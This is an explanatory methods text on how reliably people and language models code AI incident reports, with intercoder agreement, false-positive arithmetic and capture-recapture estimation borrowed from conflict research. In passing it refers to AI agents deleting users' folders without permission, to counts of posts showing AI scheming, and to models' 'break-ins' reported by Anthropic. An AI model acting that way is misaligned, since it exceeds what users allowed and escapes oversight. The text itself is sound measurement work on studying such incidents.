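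In the second stage of the project, two people coded all the reports on the Central African Republic and 93% of those on Angola, but only 28% for Burundi and 24% for the Democratic Republic of Congo. The researchers also compared good coders with bad ones. Statistical models had less unexplained variation when they used the good coders' data, and the results of an earlier study largely held up, at least in that data. A project should therefore calculate agreement for each coder as well as for the team, since the team's average can be acceptable even when one person's work needs redoing.

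Random coding errors can bias a count when the behaviour is rare, because there are far more chances to add a false case than to lose a real one. Suppose 8 of 100 reports describe misaligned behaviour, and a coder misclassifies 5% of the reports that do and 5% of those that don't. On average, the coder will miss 0.4 of the 8 real cases and wrongly count 4.6 of the other 92 reports, giving an expected count of 12.2. If the true number then doubles to 16, the expected count rises to 19.4, an increase of only 59%.

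Differences between coders can create a false trend. If a strict coder handles the reports from October and a lenient one handles those from March, the count will rise even if nothing else changes. Projects can avoid this by assigning reports to coders at random instead of by month.

### Whether an event belongs, and what its details are

Coders first decide whether a report describes an event that belongs in the dataset. If it does, they fill in the date, the harm and the other fields. Projects often test agreement on only one of these two kinds of decision.

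Suppose two coders search the same 1,000 posts and each finds 10 incidents, but only 5 incidents appear on both lists. If researchers measure agreement only on the details of those 5, they could report a perfect score even though each coder missed half of the incidents the other found.

Eck's check of ACLED's coding could not detect missing events, because it started from events already in the dataset. Only the comparison with Uppsala's total suggested that events were missing.

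One team built a dataset of protests in 30 European countries by using software to find relevant articles from ten English-language news agencies and having people code them. The coders reached acceptable agreement, but that couldn't show whether the software had discarded articles about other protests, so the team also compared its events with those in existing datasets.

Testing the first decision requires a larger or better-chosen sample, because most raw material is irrelevant. At the Observatory's rate of one credible report in about 205 screened posts, a random sample of 150 would probably contain one or none. Compilers can instead draw extra posts from near the threshold, where disagreement is most likely, and weight the results to match the full collection. Without the weighting, kappa would reflect a sample in which incidents are much more common than in the full collection.

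### Results for AI incidents

Most published tests of coder agreement on AI incidents concern the incidents' details. In *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) coded 1,331 publicly reported incidents involving children. They measured agreement between two coders on a random 150 of these before the coders discussed their answers. Alpha was 0.73 for the category of harm and 0.67 for the failure mode, meaning how the system or the people around it had failed. Kappa was only 0.58 for a flag that marked a plausible worst case when the harm could not be confirmed from the report.

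One case coded by Jiao and colleagues suggests why failure modes are harder to code than harms. An AI weapons detector at a school near Baltimore mistook a student's bag of chips for a gun, and armed police handcuffed the student. Nobody was injured, so the main harm is fairly clearly the loss of liberty. Under the codebook, coders must also choose the single failure closest to that harm. Jiao and colleagues chose poor reliability, but another coder might have chosen inadequate oversight, because nobody checked the alert before the police responded.

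Coders had most trouble separating violations of contextual norms from breaches of governance rules, and improper use from malicious use. This matters because the first two categories hold 398 and 227 incidents, together 47% of the dataset. But the first two are both types of deployment failure, and the other two are both types of misuse, so confusion within either pair does not change the total for the broader family. The finding that deployment failures (779) far outnumber failures of the model itself (196) is therefore more reliable than any ranking of the individual failure modes. Jiao and colleagues treat all findings that depend on failure modes as provisional.

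*When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj et al., 2026) tested how consistently people could classify organisations' responses to incidents. Two annotators independently labelled 300 records, choosing up to five of 32 subcategories for each, such as "Incident Investigation".

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Agreement on all 9,600 yes-or-no decisions (300 records × 32 subcategories) | About 95% |
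| Kappa, pooled over the subcategories | 0.76 |
| Labels chosen by both annotators, as a share of labels chosen by either | 66% |
| Records with identical sets of labels | 27% |
| Lowest kappa for one subcategory ("Conflict of Interest Protections") | 0.17 |

All five figures describe the same 300 records. The 95%, which is derived from the published label counts, is high mainly because the annotators left most subcategories blank. The kappa of 0.76 is encouraging for someone counting responses across thousands of incidents, but the 27% matters more to someone who wants to rely on the full coding of a single incident. Anyone studying conflicts of interest should not use the labels for them.

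*Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu, 2025) reports the highest score. This study from inside Microsoft examined 156 serious failures of a service that runs language models for customers. Five engineers sorted the failures into four root causes, and the researchers then relabelled a random sample of 31. They report agreement of about 90% and a kappa of 0.89 (95% confidence interval 0.75 to 1.00).

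A kappa of 0.89 is consistent with "about 90%" agreement only if the coders matched on 29 of 31 items, or 94%. One more disagreement would have lowered kappa to about 0.83, so the interval deserves as much attention as the 0.89.

### Double coding at CSET

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) ran the largest project in which two people coded the same records from the AI Incident Database. CSET applied its harm taxonomy to nearly 300 incidents between June 2022 and June 2024, and has since stopped. According to the AI Incident Database's *CSETv1_Annotator-1*, two annotators independently classified every incident. Colleagues then reviewed the classifications and checked a random selection before publication.

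CSET's accounts of this work describe the disagreements without reporting kappa or alpha. Hoffmann and Frase (2023) report in *Adding Structure to AI Harm* that annotators identified deaths most consistently and disagreed more often about intangible harms, such as distress, than about tangible ones, such as injury or financial loss.

One hard case involved a Scottish football club whose AI-powered camera was supposed to follow the ball. For much of a match in October 2020, it followed a referee's bald head instead, and viewers missed the action. Two coders who knew every fact of the case could still disagree, because some people would call this an inconvenience while others would say that the fans or the referee suffered emotional distress.

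CSET reduced such disagreement by breaking a large judgement into smaller questions. Before choosing a level of tangible harm, annotators recorded whether loss, damage or injury had occurred, whether the system was AI, whether its behaviour was clearly linked to the outcome, and whether there was an identifiable victim. If two annotators reached different conclusions, a reviewer could see which questions they had answered differently. Paeth and colleagues report that better definitions, examples and procedures reduced the variation but could not remove it, partly because annotators bring different cultural and personal experience.

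The wording of a rule can also cause disagreement. One of CSET's questions is whether developers or researchers tested a system in operational conditions. The published definition gives both "yes" and "no" as the answer for a test in controlled conditions, so two careful annotators could follow it and give opposite answers. The "yes" instruction looks like it was copied by mistake from the previous question.

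### Why narrow technical categories score higher

Ranganathan and colleagues gave their engineers concrete signs to look for. Invalid model weights go under model configuration, and a request that times out goes under the inference engine, the software that runs the model. CSET's first taxonomy, *CSETv0* in the AI Incident Database, used much broader causes. "Specification" means the system's behaviour did not match the true intentions of its designer or operator, "robustness" means it operated unsafely because its surroundings or inputs changed, and "assurance" means nobody could adequately monitor or control it. If an agent meets an unexpected error message and deletes a folder before anyone can stop it, a coder could argue for all three causes.

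The engineers' high score is due partly to their narrow categories. They also had internal logs and written reviews of each failure, while people coding public incidents may have only one news story. And they had a rule that when a failure had several causes, they would choose the one that appeared first in the incident summary.

For alignment failures, coders are likely to agree more often on "Did the user forbid the deletion in writing?" than on "Was the agent misaligned?" The narrower question covers only part of what researchers want to know, so a codebook needs both, with a separate agreement score for each.

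### When coders share a mistake

When an incident has multiple causes, the engineers' rule is to code the first one in the summary. This can raise agreement without making the data more accurate. Two coders who follow the rule will nearly always match, but whether the first cause mattered most depends on how the summary was written.

Coders can also make the same mistake because they rely on the same source. Two coders who relied on Anthropic's July 2026 account of its models' break-ins would probably have agreed that the models were not misaligned, and both would have had to change their answers when the company revised its view in September.

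Dorussen, Lenz and Blavoukos (2005), in *Assessing the Reliability and Validity of Expert Interviews*, argue that agreement provides some evidence of accuracy. They base this on the Condorcet Jury Theorem, which concerns groups of independent judges who are each right more often than not. If two coders each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 80% of the time, and their errors are unrelated, they will agree on 68% of cases and be right in 94% of those.

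Treating agreement as evidence of accuracy assumes that people's errors are unrelated. This is more plausible for experts who formed their views separately than for coders who learned the same rules from the same trainer. If the trainer taught two coders to treat every apology from a chatbot as an admission of deceit, they will agree on the apologies because they are making the same mistake.

Compilers need some cases with known answers, which can reveal errors that comparing coders with each other would miss. They could collect incidents where a log or a company's later admission settled what happened, give coders only the early reports, and compare the coders' answers with the outcome. These cases are not typical, since companies investigate some incidents and ignore others.

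### Training and testing coders

A workable procedure has five steps.

1. Train the coders on a few dozen reports, including ordinary bugs, jokes and cases close to the threshold. Ask them to write down the passage that supports each answer.
2. Have at least two people code a new batch independently. Hide their answers from each other and, where possible, hide the names of the AI companies, in case coders expect worse behaviour from some of them.
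3. Calculate agreement for each field and each coder, then discuss the disagreements. A coder may have overlooked a sentence, the report may lack the information, or the rule may be unclear. Only an unclear rule calls for a change to the codebook.
4. Test the revised rules on reports that nobody has discussed. Coders remember the answers to old cases, so a second test on the same batch would measure their memory as well as the rules.
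5. Keep double-coding a random share of new reports for as long as the project runs.

Ranganathan and colleagues followed much of this procedure. Two people labelled about 20% of the incidents with a draft rulebook, settled their differences and revised the rules before the five engineers began. The later test drew its 31 incidents from all five engineers' work. They describe no step to exclude incidents from the pilot, so some of the test cases may not have been new.

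Discussion will not settle every disagreement, because some language is ambiguous even to experienced coders with a tested codebook. When a project resolves those cases by consensus, it should keep the original answers and publish the agreement score from before the discussion, as Jiao and colleagues did. If one person coded most of the reports, that score is a fair guide to the quality of those rows. The published rows are probably more reliable than the score suggests if two people coded every report and settled their differences.

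Double coding in the same month cannot detect drift, because two coders may become more lenient together. Mixing old reports, with their dates hidden, into each new batch can reveal it. Suppose the coders said yes to 8 of 100 reports in October and to 12 of the same 100 in March. Their monthly count could then have risen by half without any change in how AI systems behaved.

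## Language models as coders

Two people can double-code a few hundred incidents, but the Loss of Control Observatory had 183,420 screened posts. Researchers who count protests had the same problem long before language models existed, and used software to deal with it.

### Machine coding before language models

The older programs broke each sentence of a news story into subject, verb and object, and used the verb to classify the event. In *Growing pains for global monitoring of societal events*, Wang, Kennedy and colleagues (2016) compared the Latin American protests recorded by two automated systems, GDELT and the International Crisis Early Warning System (ICEWS), which the defence company Lockheed Martin maintained. The correlation between the two systems' counts averaged only 0.32, where 1 would mean that they rose and fell together perfectly. The correlation with a hand-coded dataset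 was 0.22 for GDELT and 0.23 for ICEWS. The two systems agreed more closely on weekly and monthly counts, and during large waves of protest such as Venezuela's in early 2014.

Wang and colleagues also followed GDELT's links to the original stories. After they removed duplicates, old events and protests that were only planned, 21% of the working links pointed to a real protest. GDELT had kept adding news sources, so a spike in recorded protests could come from more protests or from more sources.

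Many of these errors came from reading one sentence at a time, since a single sentence often doesn't show that a story is about an anniversary. Language models can read the whole story together with the codebook, but they may still fail to apply the codebook.

### Whether models follow the codebook

A model may label an event a "protest" because it fits the everyday meaning of the word, regardless of the codebook's definition. Codebooks define the term differently. The Crowd Counting Consortium, which records protests in the United States, includes rallies in support of a person or issue, while another widely used scheme excludes them.

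Halterman and Keith (2024), in *Codebook LLMs*, devised several tests of whether a model follows its codebook. In one, they added a rule that a category does not apply if the document mentions an elephant, and added a line about elephants to the documents. A model that follows the codebook should drop the category only when both the rule and the elephant are present. In another, they swapped the category names but left the definitions in place. Two small open models did badly on both tests. In one stripped-down version of the codebook, removing the definitions even improved a model's score.

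On the ordinary coding task, the best F1 score was 0.65 for US protests and 0.57 for political violence in Pakistan. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a model finds most of the cases in a category and is usually right when it assigns that category. Further training on about 21,000 hand-coded examples raised the Pakistan score to 0.82, but the AI Incident Database has only about one-twelfth as many incidents.

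In *When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough*, He, Brandt and colleagues (2026) tested how well four models of similar size classified political events. Average F1 rose from 0.46 with category names alone to 0.63 with definitions, examples and rules for difficult cases. Reversing the order of the entries in this fuller codebook changed 21% of the answers, although overall accuracy stayed at about 62%. Someone counting events might never notice this, even though the set of cases available for study within a category would be different.

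Larger and newer models do respond to definitions. Mamaev, Vergani and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Definition Sensitivity in LLM Annotation of Social Science Concepts*, gave three such models competing definitions of six concepts, including protest and terrorism. Switching definitions changed 2.9% to 61.0% of the labels, depending on the concept and the model. Rewording a definition without altering its rules changed 1.4% to 22.2%. For every concept and model, switching changed more labels than rewording, which is good evidence that the models were using the definitions.

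The wording of a definition still affects a model's labels too much to ignore. When Mamaev and colleagues reworded ACLED's definition of a protest, Claude Sonnet 5 changed 16.5% of its labels. Some of those changes may be ordinary variation between runs, because the researchers controlled randomness in the other two models' answers but not in Sonnet's.

Human coders are inconsistent too. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), Nakamura, Tan and Yean, three political science PhD students, compared their own coding with that of 13 models on 100 texts from each of 14 published studies. On the seven tasks where the students agreed more, their average alpha was 0.61, and every model except the oldest scored between 0.47 and 0.64 against them. On the other seven, the students' average was 0.28, and the same models scored between 0.29 and 0.44. The models also disagreed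 with one another most on the texts the students disagreed about. When the students clarified one vague codebook, their alpha rose from 0.27 to 0.64, and most of the recent models improved as well.

Nakamura and colleagues conclude that a disagreement between a model and a person is not necessarily the model's mistake. That is fair, but the students were a low standard for comparison because they had no training and did not discuss difficult cases. Coders with similar agreement scores can also make different kinds of error. A person who makes scattered slips and a model that takes every sarcastic post literally may have the same alpha, but the model's errors will distort a count more.

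### The MIT pilot

MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot study of how well language models classify incidents for the tracker. Two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research independently classified 10 incidents under five schemes, then resolved their disagreements. The team compared the agreed answers with those of eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4, which the tracker was using at the time. The team selected the incidents by risk domain rather than at random, taking one from each of seven domains and one more from each of the three most common.

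The two expert reviewers' weighted kappa was 0.31 for the severity of harm and 0.56 for the level of risk under the EU AI Act. The severity figure is based on 100 ratings, because the reviewers rated 10 types of harm for each incident, but the EU figure is based on only 10. Several models scored above 0.31 on severity, but this is weak evidence that they code severity well, because the reviewers agreed too little to show that the scale produces stable ratings.

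On EU risk level, four of the eight models scored below zero, meaning they agreed with the settled answers less often than expected by chance. The team asked Claude Opus 4.6 to read the models' reasoning, especially where their ratings differed from the reviewers', and to propose five clarifications to the prompt. They tested each clarification separately and then all five together. With the combined prompt, Opus 4.6 matched or exceeded the human figure on all five schemes.

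The team ran those tests on the same 10 incidents, so the result is weak evidence of how the prompt will perform on others. Opus 4.6 had proposed the clarifications to correct known mistakes on these cases, and the team then chose the version that did best on them. Ten cases would be too few even if the prompt had been set in advance. If a model matches the reviewers on 7 of 10 incidents, its true agreement rate could be from about 35% to 93%.

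A pilot of this size can expose a serious fault but can't rank the better models. This one probably exposed an unclear prompt, since half the models failed on one scheme. MIT treats differences of one or two incidents as noise and plans a larger study with a set of human-reviewed incidents held back for testing. It also plans to reclassify the whole database with the new model and prompt.

### The Observatory's validation

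Shaffer Shane and colleagues tested their coding on 52 posts, some chosen to illustrate each behaviour they were looking for and others that had matched the search but showed no sign of scheming. Two experts scored every post from 0 to 9, with a weighted kappa of 0.70. The researchers averaged the two scores, after a discussion of any that differed by more than two points. They then ran nine models three times each on the same posts. Claude Opus 4.6 came closest to the average, with a kappa of 0.77, and three of the other eight models scored above 0.60. Combining Opus 4.6 with a second model brought no improvement.

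The paper reports that Opus 4.6 agreed with the experts more closely than they agreed with each other, but the two figures are not comparable. The 0.70 measures agreement between individual experts, while the 0.77 measures the model's agreement with an average of two experts, which contains less random error. If the experts' errors were independent and similar in size, a third expert of the same quality would score about 0.76 against that average, so Opus 4.6 did about as well as another expert would have. The MIT pilot has the same mismatch, because it compares models with the answers the reviewers settled on but compares the reviewers only with each other.

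With 52 posts, the 95% confidence interval around 0.77 is roughly 0.63 to 0.86. The score is probably also slightly too high, because the researchers picked the best of nine models using the same posts they scored it on.

The choice of posts matters more than their number. Very few screened posts scored 5 or more, but the test set deliberately included many good examples. The weighted kappa also doesn't measure how often the model gives an innocent post a 5.

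A check by ACLED comes closer to answering this kind of question. *LEMONADE* (2025), a paper on a multilingual dataset of ACLED events, reports that ACLED's quality team compared 1,265 randomly selected events with the codebook. Five had the wrong event type, 12 had an inaccurate location and 32 left out someone or something involved. Because the sample was large and random, the estimated share of wrong event types is fairly precise, at 0.4% (95% interval about 0.1% to 0.9%). Like Eck's earlier check, this one could not find events that ACLED's coders had missed.

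### How many of the 895 reports could be false

Opus 4.6 gave a score of 5 or higher to 895 of the 183,420 screened posts. If it wrongly accepted 0.3% of the screened posts, about 550 of the 895 would be false positives, even though it would have rejected about 99.7% of the posts it should have.

The validation can't rule this out. Suppose all 52 test posts had been innocent and Opus 4.6 had rejected every one. The 95% upper limit on its error rate would still be just under 6%, by the standard rule of thumb that the limit is about 3/*n* after *n* trials without an error. At that rate, the screened posts could produce about 11,000 false reports, twelve times the number of reports the Observatory found. Only some of the 52 posts were innocent, so the real limit is higher. To show that the rate was below 0.05%, or about 90 false reports, the researchers would need to test Opus 4.6 on about 6,000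 innocent posts without a mistake.

The Observatory's monthly figures give a tighter limit on the false-positive rate. In the first month, it reported 65 incidents among 31,159 screened posts, or about 0.2%. A false-positive rate of 0.3% would have produced about 93 false reports that month, more than the total reported. If the rate was the same every month, it was no higher than about 0.2%, and at most about 370 of the 895 reports were false.

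A constant false-positive rate also can't explain the reported rise. False positives would grow in line with the number of screened posts, which rose only 1.7-fold between the first month and the last, while incidents rose 4.9-fold. The table, which treats each false report as a separate incident, shows that false positives would make the growth look smaller than it was.

| Constant false-positive rate | False incidents, first month | False incidents, last month | Real incidents, first to last month |
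|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 65 to 319 (4.9-fold) |
| 0.1% | 31 | 53 | 34 to 266 (about 8-fold) |
| 0.2% | 62 | 107 | 3 to 212 |
| 0.3% | 93 | 160 | Impossible, as only 65 were found in the first month |

This defence of the trend assumes a constant false-positive rate. If the rate had tripled, from about 0.2% to 0.6%, false positives could account for the whole rise. That could happen even with the same model scoring every post, because the posts may have changed. In October, a typical innocent post might have been a joke about ChatGPT, which is easy to reject. By March, with more people using coding agents, it might have been a screenshot of an agent deleting a folder, with the user's permission cropped out. A tripling seems a lot to expect from this change alone, but the 52 posts provide no evidence either way.

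### When two coders come from one model family

Dataset compilers often use a second model to check the first. Allmendinger and colleagues used Claude Opus 5.5 to code all 9,001 of their incidents and Claude Sonnet 5.5 to independently code a 10% sample. Over three runs, kappa between the two models was 0.88 to 0.90 for the type of risk and 0.66 to 0.84 for the organisation that deployed the system.

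Anthropic makes both models, and they may well have learned from much of the same material. They could therefore share mistakes, as two human coders with the same trainer could. Suppose two models each answer 90 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly. If their errors are unrelated, they will agree on about 82 questions and both be wrong on about one of those. If they share 8 of their 10 errors, they will agree on 96 questions and both be wrong on 8. The shared errors raise agreement, but they also raise the share of agreed answers that are wrong, from about 1% to 8%.

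Allmendinger and colleagues resolved the disagreements manually, which can't correct a mistake that both models made. Their comparison with a human coder is better evidence. On 100 incidents, Opus 5.5 and the human had a kappa of 0.92, pooled across all labels. But a pooled figure can hide low agreement on a single field, and 100 incidents will include few examples of a rare category such as an AI system pursuing its own goals.

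Another safeguard in their codebook, which other projects could copy, is that the model must support each label with a word-for-word quotation from the source. A label is void if its quotation does not appear there, and software can check this for every row. The rule catches invented facts, but not genuine quotations that the model has misunderstood.

Models from different developers are less likely to share errors, but their errors won't be fully independent. The 13 models that Nakamura and colleagues tested came from six developers and still tended to disagree with each other on the same texts. Disagreement among such models is most useful for choosing which posts people should read.

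### When the model is replaced

Compilers change models because companies retire old ones and because they want to use better ones. Suppose the old model accepts 0.4% of screened posts and its replacement accepts 0.5% of the same posts. The count will rise by a quarter in the month of the switch. The new model may be more accurate, but this increase would not reflect a change in how AI systems behaved.

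Keeping the codebook fixed doesn't prevent this, because models apply the same words differently. Mamaev and colleagues compared the Crowd Counting Consortium's 2021 definition of a protest with its 2024 version. Switching to the 2024 version reduced the share of texts labelled as protests by 1.7 percentage points with one model and by 8.5 with another. The Observatory's count would be particularly sensitive to a new model, since most of its incidents only just reached the cut-off.

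Compilers should store the exact model version and prompt with every row. Before switching models, they should run the old and new ones on the same random sample of posts and publish how the results differ. An advantage of open-weight models, which anyone can download and keep, is that researchers can still run them years later.

### Correcting a count with hand-coded posts

Compilers can get a sound count from an imperfect model if people also code a random sample of the posts. The correction is

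corrected count = model's count + sum of (human answer − model answer) ÷ *p*

where each answer is 1 for an incident and 0 otherwise, the sum covers the hand-coded posts, and *p* is the probability that a given post was chosen for hand coding.

Suppose 10,000 posts pass screening in one month and the model accepts 300. People check a random 150 of the accepted posts and a random 500 of the 9,700 rejected ones. They overturn 30 of the accepted posts. Since they checked half of the accepted posts, each overturned post represents two, which takes 60 off the count. They also find two real incidents among the rejected posts. Each represents 19.4 posts, which adds about 39. The corrected count is 279.

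That is close to the original 300, but it is much less certain than it looks, because finding two incidents in 500 rejected posts is consistent with anything from about 5 to 140 missed incidents that month. Compilers can narrow the range by checking more of the rejected posts that scored 3 or 4, where missed incidents are most likely. They still need to give every post some chance of selection and record that chance.

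Mamaev and colleagues describe two more general versions of this method, prediction-powered inference and design-based supervised learning. Both give valid confidence intervals however inaccurate the model is, although a poor model makes the intervals wider. Such corrections matter even for good models, because fairly accurate labels can still seriously bias a later analysis, as research cited by Halterman and Keith shows.

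All of these methods need someone who can determine the right answer, which may not be possible from a cropped screenshot. One solution is to use a panel's majority answer and add the panel's disagreement to the margin of error. Nakamura and colleagues instead propose reporting a range, from the total without any ambiguous posts to the total with all of them. To avoid reading every post, they use disagreement between models to estimate which posts are ambiguous, and correct that estimate with a hand-checked random sample.

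To measure a trend, compilers need hand-coded posts from every month, because a single correction for the whole period would assume a constant error rate. The Observatory could start by having people who can't see the dates check all 65 incidents from the first month and a random 100 of the 319 from the last. If they confirmed 52 of the 65 and 60 of the 100, the corrected count would rise from 52 to about 191, or 3.7-fold instead of 4.9-fold. Checking rejected posts from both months would then show whether the share of incidents that the model missed had also changed.

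## Estimating the incidents that no source recorded

Hand-coding a sample of posts can correct for incidents that a model wrongly rejected, but not for incidents that nobody posted about. Researchers estimate the number of those by checking how much two lists of the same kind of event overlap.

### Capture and recapture

The method comes from counting animals. Biologists catch some fish, mark them, release them and later catch a second batch. If a third of the second batch has marks, the first catch was probably about a third of the fish in the lake.

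Suppose list A has 60 incidents, list B has 50, and 20 appear on both. List B found 20 of A's 60 incidents, or a third. If B also found a third of all incidents, its 50 imply a total of 150. The general formula is

estimated total = incidents on A × incidents on B ÷ incidents on both

The two lists together contain 90 different incidents out of an estimated total of about 150, so about 60 are missing from both. The 95% interval for the total is roughly 110 to 190, which accounts only for chance.

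The calculation assumes that the lists are independent, meaning that being on A doesn't change an incident's chance of being on B. Suppose B's editors read list A and copied 10 of the shared incidents from it. Those 10 are not evidence of how well B's own search works. Without them, B found 40 incidents, 10 of which are on A, and the estimated total becomes 60 × 40 ÷ 10, or 240. The two lists together still contain 90 incidents, so the estimated number missing from both rises from 60 to 150.

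Copying between lists makes them look more complete than they are. Other kinds of dependence can make them look less complete. For example, if lawyers tell clients who are suing an AI company to stop posting about it, a list of court cases and a list of posts will share too few incidents, and the estimate will be too high.

*Multiple Systems Estimation Techniques for Estimating Casualties in Armed Conflicts* (Manrique-Vallier, Price and Gohdes, 2012) describes four strong assumptions behind the method: independence, a closed population (the same incidents could have entered either list), correct matching, and an equal chance of being recorded for every incident. The table shows how some failures of these assumptions would affect the example.

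| Problem | Estimate with the problem | Estimate without it |
|---|---|---|
| B copied 10 of the shared incidents from A | 150 | 240 |
| 15 of A's incidents happened before the period B covers | 150 | 113 |
| Compilers missed 5 of the 20 true matches | 200 | 150 |
| Compilers wrongly matched 5 extra pairs | 120 | 150 |

Matching errors distort the estimated total more than they distort a simple count. Five missed matches raise the number of recorded incidents only from 90 to 95, but they raise the estimated total from 150 to 200. Compilers who keep doubtful pairs separate, as Allmendinger and colleagues did, should therefore recalculate the estimate with those pairs merged.

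The least plausible assumption for AI incidents is that each one has an equal chance of being recorded. Suppose agents delete something important in 100 cases and something trivial in 200. Two independent lists each include half of the important cases and 5% of the trivial ones, so each has 60 incidents and they share about 25. The formula gives a total of about 140, less than half of the real 300, even though no entries were copied.

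Researchers can reduce this error by estimating each group separately, but the two lists would share an average of only 0.5 trivial incidents. About 60% of the time they would share none, and the formula would then divide by zero.

### Protests and conflict in Africa

Hendrix and Salehyan (2015), in *No News Is Good News*, applied the method to their Social Conflict Analysis Database, treating the Associated Press and Agence France-Presse as the two lists. They estimated that the agencies together reported about 76% of all events in Africa, and so missed roughly one event for every three they reported.

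The share of events missed was much smaller for more significant events. Both agencies were more likely to cover an event if it was deadly, large, or met with government repression. These results indicate which comparisons the data can support, since a count of deadly riots needs less correction than a count of small marches.

They also show that events did not have equal chances of being recorded, so the 76% is probably too high. Two international agencies look for similar stories, and a small march in a remote town may have almost no chance of being covered by either. Demarest and Langer collected comparisons from different data that suggest the same problem, with international news covering at most 5% of the protests and riots in national newspapers. The 76% is best read as a share of the events that an international agency could plausibly have covered.

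### Disputed estimates of war deaths

With three lists, researchers can test for some kinds of dependence. Suppose list C has 40 incidents, of which 20 are also on A and 16 are also on B. If A and B were independent, about 8 of C's incidents would be on both (20 × 16 ÷ 40). If 12 are on both, A and B probably share a source or tend to include the same kind of incident. Statistical models can adjust for this dependence between pairs of lists. However, no test can check the crucial assumption about the incidents missing from all three lists. Manrique-Vallier and colleagues also warn that adding lists makes the effects of violating the assumptions harder to predict.

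The best-known dispute concerns Peru's war between the state and Shining Path, a Maoist guerrilla group, from 1980 to 2000. *How many Peruvians have died?* (Ball, Asher and colleagues, 2003), a study for the country's truth commission, estimated 69,280 deaths. The commission had documented about 25,000. The state appeared to be responsible for most of the documented deaths, but the study estimated that Shining Path had killed more people than the state.

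Rendon (2019), in *Capturing correctly*, objected that the commission had used an unusual, indirect method to reach this result. Lists other than the commission's own contained few killings by Shining Path, so in most areas the lists overlapped too little to estimate those killings directly. The analysts instead estimated a combined total and subtracted a separate estimate of the state's killings. Using direct estimates, Rendon estimated a total of about 48,000 deaths, with the state responsible for a much larger share.

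Direct estimates for Shining Path were possible in only 9 of 59 areas. Two of the commission's analysts replied that lists tend to overlap most where they are most complete, so extrapolating from those nine areas underestimates the total. They also matched the commission's records with a later government census of victims, which raised the number of documented killings by Shining Path to 17,687. They calculated that the direct method gives a total of only 15,089, which is impossible because it is lower than the documented count. Rendon calculated the direct estimate as 18,341 and pointed out that the new documented count was much closer to this than to the commission's estimate of 31,331.

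That last argument is weak because a documented total is only a minimum, so it can rule out an estimate below it but can't confirm one just above it. The criticism of extrapolating from well-covered areas is stronger, though it doesn't show that the commission's subtraction was accurate. Two estimates based on much the same records, with methods that both look defensible, differed by about 21,000 deaths, nearly as many as the commission had documented.

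A more recent estimate for Gaza used hospital records, an online Health Ministry survey and obituaries on social media. According to The Lancet's press release, *Deaths from traumatic injury in Gaza ‘exceptionally high’ and under-reported*, researchers estimated 64,260 deaths from traumatic injury between 7 October 2023 and 30 June 2024, against an official count of 37,877. The estimate is about 70% higher than the count. The 41% given in the press release is how far the count falls below the estimate.

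The estimate's 95% interval ran from 55,298 to 78,525. Two of the three lists came from the same ministry, which makes their independence doubtful. Mike Spagat, an expert on war casualties who was not involved in the study, called it good evidence of a higher toll but said the figure was "a lot more uncertain" than the paper suggested, according to the NZ Herald. The researchers averaged several models of how the lists depended on one another, but their interval can't account for dependence that all the models missed.

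### Asking the coders

When researchers have no independent second list, they can ask people who know the sources well. For *The underreported death toll of wars*, Vesco, Randahl and colleagues (2026) surveyed the people who code the Uppsala conflict data. Thirteen coders answered separately in May and June 2023, after a workshop on uncertainty and probability.

The coders considered events with recorded death tolls from 0 to 100,000 and rated how likely the true number was to fall within each of several ranges. For an event with 13 recorded deaths, one coder's answers implied a 64% chance that 13 was right, a 19% chance of 14 to 24 deaths and a 12% chance of 4 to 12. The researchers then fitted a curve that predicts such answers for any recorded toll.

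In the 2024 preprint, Vesco and colleagues report that the coders' answers implied about two deaths for events where the data record one (under-reporting of around 100%), and about 130 where they record 100 (around 30%). Above 23,000 deaths, the coders thought the data slightly overstated the toll.

People who only download a dataset can't see some of the rules used to code it. When a news report mentions "many" deaths without a number, Uppsala's coders enter 3. A recorded 3 therefore often means "3 or more" and is less precise than a recorded 4. An AI incident dataset that turned "deleted loads of my files" into a number would need to publish its rule for doing so.

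The survey measures coders' beliefs about the number of deaths. Vesco and colleagues tested their curve by leaving out one coder at a time, which shows how well it predicts the omitted coder's opinion. If all 13 coders underestimate deaths in places without journalists, the test won't detect it. The estimates also cover only deaths in events that Uppsala recorded. A similar survey for AI incidents could improve an estimate of how many people a known data leak affected, but not of how many leaks nobody reported.

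### How far the AI databases overlap

The AI Incident Database, AIAAIC and the OECD's monitor all draw on the same pool of news. Popchanovska and colleagues collected 9,705 entries from the three and represented each entry by a single news article. When Allmendinger and colleagues merged the databases, they began by joining records with the same article URL or AI Incident Database number.

Of the 9,001 incidents in the merged total, the OECD's monitor alone supplied 6,129, so at least 68% were missing from both hand-curated databases. The published totals don't show how many of the other 2,872 the OECD's monitor had also recorded, and the estimate depends almost entirely on that number.

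| Share of the 2,872 also in the OECD's monitor | Estimated total |
|---|---|
| All | 9,001 |
| Half | 15,130 |
| A quarter | 27,388 |

Even with the right number, the estimate would be unreliable. Shared news sources increase the overlap, which lowers the estimate. Rows that don't describe a single event raise it, because they have no counterpart in the curated databases. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) reports that such rows include composite stories, explanations of patterns and accounts of potential vulnerabilities. Nobody has measured either effect, so there is no reason to expect them to cancel out.

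The MIT AI Incident Tracker would make an even worse second list because, as Kumar and colleagues note, it only re-annotates the AI Incident Database's records. If the tracker contained all of those records, the formula would give an estimate of zero incidents missing from the database.

Compilers should still publish the overlaps, because they show which sources add new incidents. *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* (2026) does this for aviation. It combines accident records from 128 sources and includes a matrix of how many accidents each pair of sources shares. The Aviation Safety Network and the Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives share the most, with 3,354. Many of the other large overlaps are between an official investigator and a compilation that rewrites its reports, so those sources are not independent. For the three AI databases, a complete table of overlaps would need only seven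 numbers: the incidents found in each database alone, in each pair and in all three.

### More independent lists

Posts by users, company logs and regulators' files would make better lists, because an incident can enter each by a different route. The Loss of Control Observatory has a list of posts. Companies have far more complete records of their own systems, as Ezell and colleagues point out, but outsiders can't see them. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes plans to add open submissions, court rulings and regulators' decisions to the monitor's news reports.

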